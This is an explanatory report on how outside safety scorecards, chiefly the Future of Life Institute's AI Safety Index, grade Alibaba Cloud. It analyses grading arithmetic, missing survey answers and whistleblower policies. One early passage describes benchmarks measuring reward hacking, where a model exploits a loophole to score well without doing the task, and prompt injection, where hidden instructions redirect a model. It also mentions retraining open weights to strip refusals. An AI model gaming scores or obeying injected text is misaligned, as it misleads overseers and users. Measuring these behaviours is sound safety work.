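# How outside safety scorecards rate Alibaba Cloud against other frontier AI developers

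## Alibaba Cloud and the organisations that rate AI safety

Alibaba Cloud is the cloud-computing business of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce company. It also develops Qwen, a family of AI models that write text and code and interpret images. Alibaba introduced the first Qwen models in 2023 and has released new versions several times a year since.

Many Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run or change the model on their own computers. Alibaba often doesn't release the weights of its strongest models. In 2025 it released the weights of most Qwen 3 models but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, on its own servers, where customers pay to use it.

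Once Alibaba publishes a model's weights, a user can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and Alibaba can neither detect nor undo this. For this reason, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition of the best-known safety scorecard, criticised Meta for publishing the weights of its frontier models. However, outside researchers can study an open-weight model as closely as they like without asking the developer, which they cannot do with Qwen3-Max.

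### Rating a company and testing a model

A safety scorecard is a published comparison of how AI developers handle the risks of their systems. The people who make scorecards hope that companies will dislike ranking below their competitors and improve to raise their rank.

Some raters grade the company by reading its policies, its research papers and the documents it publishes with each model. They look for what it has promised, who can stop a launch, and whether employees can report a danger without losing their jobs. The weakness of this method is that the company decides what to publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes in the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and has to assume official company reports are truthful. A low grade for a company that publishes little could therefore mean that it does little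 about safety, or that it does a fair amount but doesn't publish it.

Other raters test the models themselves, giving each one the same tasks and counting the failures, so a developer's publicity cannot influence the result. A recent example is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one group of tests measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

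Tests don't show whether a company would delay a profitable release, and results for one model may not apply to the company's other models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Another Google model was near the bottom of a different list in the same tracker. In July, the Index's reviewers had given Google DeepMind a single C for the whole company.

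The AI Safety Index mostly rates companies, but one of its six domains, current harms, includes their models' scores on safety benchmarks that other organisations run. Stanford's transparency index covers only disclosure. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, tests models.

### Who does the rating

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. Its *Finances* page describes its funding and spending. Elon Musk funded its first AI safety grant programme shortly after the founding. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Part of his 2021 gift serves as an endowment, which the Institute drew on to cover its spending in 2025, when it raised little money. It spent $46.2 million that year, more than half of it on grants to charities. It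 spent more on media and outreach ($5.8 million) than on its own staff ($5.0 million). It refuses donations from governments, big technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, a rater funded by the companies it rates. But Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has donated to the Institute and sits on its five-member board, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the Index. The Institute says that Tallinn is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. It also leaves the grading to a panel of outside academics and advocates, and Musk's early funding has not visibly helped his company xAI, which the panel failed in July 2026. Tallinn's tie to Anthropic seems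 a reason for some caution about Anthropic's first place, but it has no obvious bearing on Alibaba's place near the bottom.

The Future of Life Institute's political aims matter more for Alibaba. It lobbies in the United States and the European Union, and low grades help its case. When it published the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, argued that the results prove self-regulation has failed and that only legally binding standards would be enough. Press coverage can make a similar argument. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the July 2026 grades as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have anything durable to replace it.

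The Institute's aims also show up in the Index. One of its 37 items of evidence is whether a company has endorsed a statement, organised by the Institute in October 2025, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that disagrees with the campaign, or has nothing to do with it, has one more gap in its record. The effect on a grade is probably small, since the item is one of ten in its domain, but its inclusion is a good indication of what the Institute thinks a responsible AI company should do.

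Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models is part of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which accepts gifts and corporate memberships, so the centre isn't wholly separate from the industry. A foundation model is a large model that other products build on. The centre publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores how much a developer discloses about such a model and its use. The researchers evidently care about disclosure, which they think developers owe the public. A developer that is very open about a dangerous model could still score well.

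Concordia AI is an AI safety and governance consultancy that publishes on Chinese work in the field for readers abroad. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests models from many developers for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and tracks the results. Chinese developers are plausible clients for Concordia AI, and it has to keep working under Chinese regulators. Either could tempt it to go easy on a large Chinese company. The temptation is weaker for test results than for commentary, because other researchers can download an open-weight Qwen model and run similar tests. Concordia AI also routinely reads Chinese documents and talks to Chinese developers, which few Western raters do.

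These organisations also borrow from one another. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute used Stanford's transparency index as a piece of evidence, and it still uses two of Stanford's safety benchmarks. To assess company safety frameworks (published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards), the Institute takes its indicators and some of its evidence from the French nonprofit SaferAI, but its own panel does the scoring. Its assessment of AI safety research starts from AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Poor marks for one company on several scorecards are therefore weaker confirmation than they appear.

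### Which ratings include Alibaba

Alibaba is in the AI Safety Index, the FMTI and Concordia AI's monitor. It appears to be missing from three other projects that people often cite alongside them.

| Rating | What it covers | Latest date | Is Alibaba in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Company policies and practices in six domains, with some benchmark scores | July 2026 | Yes, since December 2025 |
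| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford) | How much a developer discloses | December 2025 | Yes, for Qwen 3 |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitor (Concordia AI) | Model tests for severe risks | Continuing | Yes, for Qwen models |
| SaferAI's ratings | Published safety frameworks | July 2026 | Apparently not; it has published no framework |
| AI Lab Watch | What leading developers do to avert catastrophe | September 2025 | Apparently not |
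| Trackers of the Seoul summit pledges | Whether signatories kept their promises | Varies by tracker | Apparently not; it did not sign |

Alibaba did not ask to be rated and has given the raters little help. Alibaba Cloud did not answer the questionnaires that the Institute sends to each company, either for December 2025 or for July 2026. Stanford asks developers to submit a report on themselves. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that Alibaba was one of six that did not, so the researchers collected the information by hand and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Anthropic, the top company in the Institute's Index, was another of the six, so a missing report is poor evidence that a developer is careless.

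Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists one model for each of 13 companies, and Alibaba's is Qwen 3, a largely open-weight family. Publishing weights is itself a substantial disclosure, so Alibaba's score may not hold for the closed models it sells as its best.

SaferAI does not rate Alibaba because it analyses published safety frameworks, and Alibaba has none. The Seoul trackers follow companies that signed commitments at an AI summit in South Korea in May 2024, promising to publish such frameworks and set conditions for pausing development. Alibaba did not sign, although its Chinese competitor Zhipu AI did. AI Lab Watch covers a short list of developers that does not include Alibaba, so the Institute has had to add research by companies outside that list when it compiles its own evidence.

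Alibaba's absence from SaferAI's table proves very little by itself about the company's safety. Having no safety framework is arguably worse than having a weak one, but the AI Safety Index's reviewers already judge Alibaba on that directly. Amazon is in Stanford's index but has never been in the AI Safety Index, and neither has Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Amazon's absence does not show that it is safer or more dangerous than Google.

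### How a company gets into the Index

The Future of Life Institute chose companies for the July 2026 edition partly by their rankings on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It used the rankings from 11 April 2026, along with historical data showing which companies had stayed near the front over time. It also checked whether each company was still investing in new frontier systems, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

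The Institute explained its reasoning for only one company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because it continued to invest in very advanced AI. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off. Z.ai, another Chinese company, would have met the Asian requirement alone, so Alibaba Cloud was most likely included because of its spending and Qwen's standing on Arena. The regional rule probably mattered only for Mistral, the sole European company.

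Arena's voters choose the answer they prefer, so their votes are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. A high ranking leads safety organisations to assess a company but does not directly affect its grade.

The number of Chinese companies in the Index has grown with nearly every edition. For the first edition, in December 2024, the Future of Life Institute selected six companies that it expected to be capable of building the most powerful models by 2025. It included one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, so that the list would represent leading developers worldwide. Zhipu AI placed fourth, ahead of xAI and Meta. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies and added DeepSeek. Both Chinese companies failed. The Institute cautioned readers about those two grades because the panel had scored companies on habits of self-governance and information sharing that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate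 culture, and because China already regulated advanced AI.

Alibaba Cloud first appeared in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where it came last of eight companies with a D-. That edition also covered two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The July 2026 edition kept all three and added Mistral, bringing the total to nine. Any trend in Alibaba Cloud's marks therefore rests on two editions about seven months apart.

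The Future of Life Institute publishes the Index twice a year. It released the last winter edition on 2 December 2025, as Cumming (2025) announced on its behalf in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. On 2 December 2026 the Institute's home page still listed the summer edition, so the July 2026 grades are the current ones.

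## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into a grade

The Future of Life Institute has used much the same procedure since it first graded Alibaba Cloud in December 2025. Its staff collect evidence about each company and sort it into tables. A panel of outside experts reads the tables and gives each company letter grades. The Institute then averages the grades into a single score.

The July 2026 evidence covers 37 indicators, which are specific things the Institute checks, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models. The Institute groups the indicators into six domains:

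- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests for dangerous abilities that a company runs on its main model, or lets outsiders run.
- Current harms (9): how the company's models score on safety benchmarks, how it protects users, and its record of serious incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks (4): the quality of its published safety framework, if it has one.
- Existential safety (4): whether it has a plan, and does research, for keeping control of future AI that could match or surpass people.
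- Governance and accountability (4): its legal structure and its protection of employees who report dangers.
- Information sharing (10): what it tells the public and governments, which voluntary pledges it has signed, and its stance on AI safety laws.

### What the reviewers read

The Institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: the documents that companies release with their models, research papers, policies, interviews with executives and results on outside benchmarks. The staff preferred a company's own documents to news reports, but relied on journalists for practices that companies had not disclosed. On 20 April they also emailed every company a questionnaire about practices that companies seldom describe in public.

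The staff then arranged this material into grading sheets, one set for each domain. For each indicator, a sheet gives a definition, the reason for including it, any related laws, and an entry for each company. The entries vary greatly in length. On tests of whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's entry lists five kinds of evaluation and explains how the company ran them, while the entry for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max reads only "Not Mentioned".

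The reviewers see a summary written by the Institute's staff. If the staff overlooked a document that Alibaba published only in Chinese, for example, a reviewer could consider it only if they already knew about it. The summary includes notes on Chinese regulation for each domain, and in July the Institute added the relevant parts of new state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers are free to ignore this background material.

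### How the reviewers grade

Seven people volunteered for the July panel, according to the Future of Life Institute. Six work at universities, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Yi Zeng of Renmin University, who also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is the only member based in China.

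Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, so bug bounties, for example, have no separate grade. They could also add comments and recommendations.

The sheets define each letter grade so that reviewers grade in similar ways. In information sharing, a company earns an A if it publishes detailed and verifiable information, cooperates fully with outside evaluations and campaigns for stronger safety rules. It earns a D if it rarely discloses anything meaningful, cooperates little or inconsistently, and plays down risks or discourages oversight. These kinds of conduct don't always go together. If a company published almost nothing but never opposed a safety law, a reviewer would have to decide which fact mattered more.

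Reviewers also decide how much each indicator counts, because the Future of Life Institute sets no weights within a domain. One reviewer might care mostly about whether outsiders tested a model before release, while another cares mostly about the company's own tests. This lets experts ignore trivial indicators, but the Institute acknowledges that it makes grading somewhat less consistent between panellists and between domains.

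Each domain has a fixed weight of one sixth of the overall score, whether it contains four indicators or ten. If a reviewer treated all the indicators in a domain equally, each one in safety frameworks would be worth 1/24 of the overall score and each one in information sharing 1/60. Alibaba does badly in a sixth of the Index because it hasn't published one document, a safety framework.

The reviewers are supposed to grade each company against these fixed descriptions, regardless of how the others do, so all nine could fail, or all nine could get a B. The companies are ranked only after the Institute has calculated the scores.

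### How letters become a score

The Institute converts each letter into a number on the American grade-point scale:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The Institute averages the numbers from everyone who graded a domain to get the domain score, averages the six domain scores to get the overall score, and then converts the results back into letters. Its grade tables show the overall score to two decimal places but only a letter for each domain. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a D came from four reviewers who each gave a D or from two who gave a C and two who gave an F.

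The reviewers sometimes disagree. In July, some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

### What changed between the editions

The Future of Life Institute used 35 indicators in its December 2025 index. In July it kept all of them and added two to the current harms domain, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use of their AI. It also assessed newer models, replacing Qwen3-Max with Qwen 3.5 Max for Alibaba.

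The December panel had eight members. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley then left, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined. This small change to the panel could be a large one for a domain that only a few people grade. The Institute required at least three graders per domain in December, but did not repeat that rule in its account of the July method.

If three reviewers give a company a C, a D and an F in some domain, the average is 1.0, which is a D. If a new reviewer replaces the one who gave the C and gives a D-, the average drops to 0.57, which is an F, even though the other two reviewers haven't changed their minds and the company may have done nothing differently. It's impossible to tell whether anything like this happened to Alibaba while the individual grades stay confidential, but the possibility is a reason to be careful when comparing editions.

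### Alibaba's grades

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | F |
| Current harms | D+ | C- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |
| Overall grade | D- | D- |
| Overall score | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Rank | 8th of 8 | 6th of 9 |

Alibaba's grades rose in two domains, fell in three and stayed the same in one. Its best grade in either edition was a C- for current harms in July, after its models did better than reviewers expected on safety benchmarks.

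Based on the letter grades alone, it lost 1.0 points in risk assessment, 0.6 in governance and 0.3 in information sharing, and gained 0.4 in current harms and 0.7 in safety frameworks. Averaged over six domains, the net loss of 0.8 points would lower the overall score by about 0.13. The published score fell slightly less, by 0.11.

### How the score fell while the rank rose

Alibaba climbed two places because companies that had been just above it fell much further.

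| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | -0.55 |
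| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | |

In December, five companies had scores between 0.98 and 1.17, and Alibaba had the lowest score of the five. By July, xAI and DeepSeek had each lost more than half a point and dropped below Alibaba. Mistral joined the Index in ninth and last place, so its addition did not lower Alibaba's rank.

If xAI and DeepSeek had kept their December scores, Alibaba's 0.87 would have ranked eighth of nine, ahead of only Mistral, so its rise to sixth is poor evidence that it became safer. The fall in its score is also weak evidence that it became less safe, because seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower. The average change across all eight, including Meta's gain, was a drop of 0.16. The published grades can't show whether most of the industry got worse or the panel got stricter.

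### Why the letters don't average to the score

Averaging Alibaba's July letter grades does not reproduce its published score. The grades F, C-, D-, F, D- and D are worth 0, 1.7, 0.7, 0, 0.7 and 1.0. Their average is 0.68, but the published score is 0.87. Z.ai's grades (F, C-, D-, F, F and D) average 0.57, but its published score is 0.88.

The Institute averages the underlying numerical domain scores, and each letter grade marks the bottom of a band. A domain score from 0.7 up to just under 1.0 is a D-, and anything lower is an F. The overall grades follow the same rule. xAI's 0.65 is therefore an F, though it is closer to a D- than to zero, and Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. The Institute applied the rule inconsistently in July, when it listed OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and as a C+ in the text on the same page.

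The F band is by far the widest, so an F can stand for different results. If three reviewers fail a company and a fourth gives it a D, the domain score is 0.25. The published letter is an F, but the 0.25 still counts towards the overall score.

At least one reviewer must have given Z.ai a passing mark in a domain that it officially failed. Its overall score of 0.88 means that its six domain scores add up to about 5.3. The three domains where it got a C-, a D- and a D can contribute at most 4.3, with each score at the top of its band. The remaining point must come from the three domains where it got an F.

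Alibaba's letter grades fit any overall score from 0.68 to just under 1.12. The scores behind its two Fs, in risk assessment and existential safety, could both be close to zero only if its other four scores were almost at the top of their bands, so it seems more likely that some reviewers gave it a little credit in those two domains.

### How much a small gap means

In July, Z.ai came fifth and Alibaba sixth, 0.01 apart. They got the same letter in five domains, but in governance Alibaba got a D- and Z.ai an F. Z.ai ranked higher only because it scored slightly higher within the same letter bands in other domains. The Institute gave both companies the same three recommendations, word for word.

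Fifth and sixth place in July are best read as a tie, because one reviewer could have reversed the order. Raising a single grade by one step, such as from a D- to a D, adds 0.3 to that reviewer's mark. If three people graded the domain, its score rises by 0.1 and the overall score by 0.017. If all seven reviewers graded it, the overall score rises by 0.007, which is still about the size of the gap between the two places.

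Newspapers tend to report the order even when scores are close. In December The Independent wrote that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades and that Alibaba Cloud came just behind DeepSeek. The two were 0.04 apart, a gap reviewers could have closed by changing two or three grades by one step each. Z.ai, also Chinese, actually scored 0.02 higher than Meta.

The letter grades can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from just above the C+ line to just below it, so the Future of Life Institute put a downward arrow beside the company in its July table. Alibaba's score fell by 0.11, from 0.98 to 0.87, but it got no arrow because both scores are a D-.

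A one-step change in a domain grade could reflect almost any movement within two neighbouring bands. Alibaba's rise from D+ to C- in current harms might be a move from 1.69 to 1.70, or from 1.3 to 1.99. Its falls in risk assessment and governance are stronger evidence of change, because each skipped a whole band and so must be a drop of more than 0.3. The change of panel could still account for part of those falls.

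Larger differences in score are more reliable. Alibaba and Anthropic are 1.79 points apart, and no plausible change of reviewers would close that gap. Axios reported that xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Its fourth place in December meant little, but its score dropped by 0.52, more than twice the spread of the five companies that were bunched together at the time.

### What the missing survey cost Alibaba

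For the December edition, the Future of Life Institute sent companies its questionnaire on 13 October 2025 and gave them until 31 October to reply. Five of the eight did, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did not. In 2026, five of the nine companies replied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI did not. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated AFP story.

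The Institute says the 2026 survey has 35 questions, but the published copy has 34. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about the company's internal use of its own models, and nine about safety practices and teams. Most are multiple choice, and companies may skip any question. The Institute publishes the answers, so a company can't use the survey to tell reviewers something in confidence.

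A company can, however, get credit for something it hasn't otherwise published. Meta told the Institute that it has an unpublished whistleblower policy, and described whom the policy protects and where employees can report. If Alibaba has a similar internal policy, the reviewers could not have learned of it from the company.

Answering is also one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on that indicator would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That would have put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai in July and DeepSeek in December.

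Alibaba may have lost more in governance, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. Survey answers that raised its governance grade from a D- to Meta's D+ would have added another 0.1 to its overall score. Both gains together would have brought the score to about 1.04, which is a D, and put Alibaba in fifth place. These estimates are generous because they assume Alibaba had good answers to give.

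Z.ai's experience suggests that a reply with little information does little to raise a company's grade. On whistleblowing, Z.ai answered that nothing had changed since the previous year, which let it skip the rest of the section. On outside testing, it answered that it had commissioned none. Its governance grade still fell from a D to an F. The reviewers praised Z.ai for being more open than its Chinese peers, perhaps partly because of its answers, but it got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba.

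Score changes between editions are weak evidence of how much answering the survey affects a company's grade. Meta started answering and gained 0.22, while xAI stopped and lost 0.52, but DeepSeek, which answered neither time, lost even more than xAI. In governance, the domain with the most survey questions, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all fell from a D to an F, though Z.ai had answered both times. Not answering probably lowered Alibaba's rank by a place or two and perhaps its overall grade by one step, but most of the gap between Alibaba and the leading companies has other causes.

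## Governance and whistleblower protection

Alibaba's governance grade fell from a D+ in December 2025 to a D- in July 2026, although the Institute's staff gave the reviewers no new evidence about the company. One of the domain's four indicators is whether a company's legal structure lets directors put safety ahead of profit. The other three are how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who reported problems. Employees see test results and shortcuts that outsiders never hear about, so whistleblowing matters most at companies that publish little.

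On the grading scale, a D means weak governance with vague roles and limited reporting channels, and an F means governance is absent or exists in name only.

### Company structure

The Future of Life Institute's staff described Alibaba Cloud's company structure only as "For-profit company". They gave Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral the same entry, and Google DeepMind nearly the same, so this indicator can't explain why those companies got different grades.

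Anthropic and OpenAI do better on this indicator. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A trust of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a growing share of its board, and eventually the majority. A nonprofit foundation still controls OpenAI. Nobody knows how well either arrangement would work if safety became very expensive.

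Alibaba's structure is more unusual than the staff's entry suggests. Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement*, a stock exchange filing from May 2026, describes a Cayman Islands company in which the Alibaba Partnership, a group of mostly senior managers, has special rights to nominate directors. Hong Kong's listing rules class these as weighted voting rights, which give some people more control than their shares alone would. In principle, the managers could hold back a dangerous model even if investors objected. But their nomination rights don't require them to put safety first, so a fuller entry would probably not have raised the grade.

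The governance sheet lists no ethics or safety committee at Alibaba. Alibaba's *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026), its annual environmental, social and governance report, describes one internal committee that sets yearly sustainability goals and another that approves them, which is not the same as having the authority to stop a launch. The reviewers credited Alibaba for having dedicated safety teams, but under safety frameworks rather than governance.

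### How the Institute scores whistleblowing policies

The staff sort policy transparency into three tiers: no transparency, parts of the policy published, and the full policy published. Companies can go further by publishing the number of reports they receive and their outcomes, as the Institute says Microsoft and Siemens do.

The staff found no public whistleblowing policy at Alibaba, but did find a Code of Ethics that refers to internal whistleblowing procedures, asks employees to report violations to a Compliance Officer, and forbids retaliation. That fits the middle tier. Alibaba filed the copy they used with the US securities regulator in 2014, nine years before it introduced Qwen.

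To judge quality, the Future of Life Institute's staff score each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, with support from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people in the industry flag risks. Most items come from international standards, such as the EU's whistleblowing directive, and four are specific to AI. An item scores 0 if the staff find no information about it.

The overall score appears to be the average of five group averages, since that calculation reproduces the published figures for Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The groups differ in size, so each AI item counts for a twentieth of the overall score and each item on reporting channels for a fortieth.

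| July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels (8 items) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigations (5) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions (4) | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall policy score | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Governance grade | B | C | D+ | D- | F |

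Alibaba scored above zero on six of the 29 items. It got a 7 for the range of misconduct that employees can report and a 2 on each of the other five.

Alibaba scored zero for AI safety provisions partly because it has no safety framework. One of the four items is whether a company protects employees who report breaches of its framework, so Alibaba loses marks for the same gap in two domains.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy between the two editions. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, so employees have a written route for reporting that the company has broken its own safety rules. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is weaker on AI but better on follow-up after a report. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic got 0 for both. No company scored any points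 for checking, in the year after an investigation, whether the person who reported had suffered for it.

These scores are fairly noisy. OpenAI, Google and Meta each went from 10 to 0 on anonymous two-way reporting between December and July, though OpenAI and Meta kept full marks for having an outside firm run a reporting line. Meta's overall policy score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 after it answered the Institute's questionnaire, mostly because its AI items went from 0 to 8. A gap of a few tenths between two companies therefore means little, but Alibaba is more than four points behind Meta. Alibaba scored the same on every item in both editions.

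### Alibaba's own reporting pages

The Institute's staff seem to have missed a newer reporting channel. Alibaba has a public page for reporting employee misconduct to its Integrity Compliance Department, where it promises not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who provides information "in good faith". Elsewhere on its site, it invites anyone, including outsiders, to report questionable conduct to the department.

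Alibaba International Digital Commerce, the group's overseas commerce business, publishes related rules in its *Note for Reporting*. It promises to treat reports in strict confidence, encourages people to give their names, and reserves the right to take legal action over deliberately false reports. Its list of reportable offences includes disclosing the business's confidential information, so under rules like these, an employee who leaked worrying test results could be reported.

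According to Alibaba's *Business integrity* page, every employee must complete training and pass an exam on its Code of Business Conduct each year. The group also publishes a policy against bribery and corruption that applies to all staff.

A generous scorer could use these pages to give Alibaba full marks for protecting good-faith reports, for confidentiality, for the range of people covered and for staff training, and raise its accessibility mark from 2 to 8. Its policy score would then rise from 0.5 to about 1.8, still less than half of Meta's. With that score, some reviewers might have graded Alibaba a little higher, and even a small rise in the domain grade would have put it ahead of Z.ai overall.

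The pages would be less useful to someone worried about a model, because Alibaba limits the Integrity Compliance channel to ethical issues about its employees. An engineer could probably use it to report a manager who hid a failed safety test. It's much less clear that the channel covers an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous even though everyone followed the rules.

### The 2021 retaliation case

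The reviewers criticized Alibaba mainly for its "retaliation against [a] sexual assault whistleblower". The Future of Life Institute's account of the case cites 2021 reports by The Guardian and the German broadcaster DW.

One of Alibaba's employees told the company that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her. Alibaba ignored her complaints, so she went public in August 2021. The Institute identifies her only as Ms Zhou. Her post spread across Alibaba's intranet and then Chinese social media. Alibaba fired the manager, and Daniel Zhang, then its chief executive, called the incident "shameful" and promised zero tolerance for harassment.

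In November 2021 Alibaba fired Zhou as well, for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation. It also dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the case. The following month a vice president who had resigned over the scandal sued Zhou for defamation and denied ignoring her complaint. The Institute's account does not give the result of the lawsuit, and its staff carried the account over from the December 2025 edition to the July 2026 edition without updating it.

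The case had nothing to do with AI and happened two years before the first Qwen models. The Institute doesn't identify anyone involved as an Alibaba Cloud employee. The argument for counting it is that a company's reaction to one kind of embarrassing report is some guide to its reaction to another. Alibaba could use its stated reasons for firing Zhou equally well against an engineer who went public about a suppressed safety test, and the ten other dismissals would give that engineer's colleagues a good reason to stay quiet. The case is strong evidence of how Alibaba treated staff who went public in 2021, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave now, under a different chief executive.

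The staff's instructions partly allow for this. Reviewers are supposed to give evidence from the last 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, so the Zhou case should have counted at the lower weight in both editions.

Another objection is that a large company with a long press record will have more scandals to find than a small one. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have far fewer employees and no reported retaliation cases. According to the Institute, China also has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, so the lack of reported cases at DeepSeek and Z.ai could mean that employees were afraid to speak.

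This objection is sound in principle, but it made little difference in July. Alibaba might have kept its D+ without the Zhou case, but all three companies with clean records got an F, still below Alibaba. The Institute listed the same policy score, 0.5, for Mistral and Alibaba, although Mistral's marks on the individual items work out at only 0.1.

The Institute also counts cases unrelated to AI against Western companies. Google's entry includes a sales employee in London who claimed that the company made her redundant for reporting that a manager made sexual remarks to clients, even though a tribunal judge later dismissed her claims. By the same standard, the Alibaba case belongs in that company's entry, but the Institute's staff should have found out how it ended and whether Alibaba has changed its procedures since.

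### Good policies and bad conduct

Meta's written policy is much better than Alibaba's, but there is also a more recent case against Meta. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, left Meta, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company. She later published a critical memoir, and Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting it, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Reviewers said that enforcing the agreement lowered Meta's grade. Meta and Alibaba both scored 0 on the item about whether such agreements exempt safety reports.

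Meta still got a D+, two steps above Alibaba. The reviewers seem to have given credit for a written policy even when they thought the company's conduct undermined it.

OpenAI's record may have hurt its grade more. Its policy score is only 0.3 below Anthropic's, and both are public benefit corporations, but OpenAI got a C and Anthropic a B. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination, and the reviewers listed the firing among the cases that didn't fit a company's policy. Anthropic has had no publicly known retaliation case since the summer of 2025.

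### Why Alibaba fell to a D- and Z.ai to an F

In December the Future of Life Institute published the numerical score behind each domain grade. Alibaba scored 1.34 in governance, the highest of the five lower-ranked companies, followed by Meta (1.28), xAI (1.20), DeepSeek (1.14) and Z.ai (1.08). The July report gives only letter grades, but Alibaba's D- means its score fell by between 0.34 and 0.64 points.

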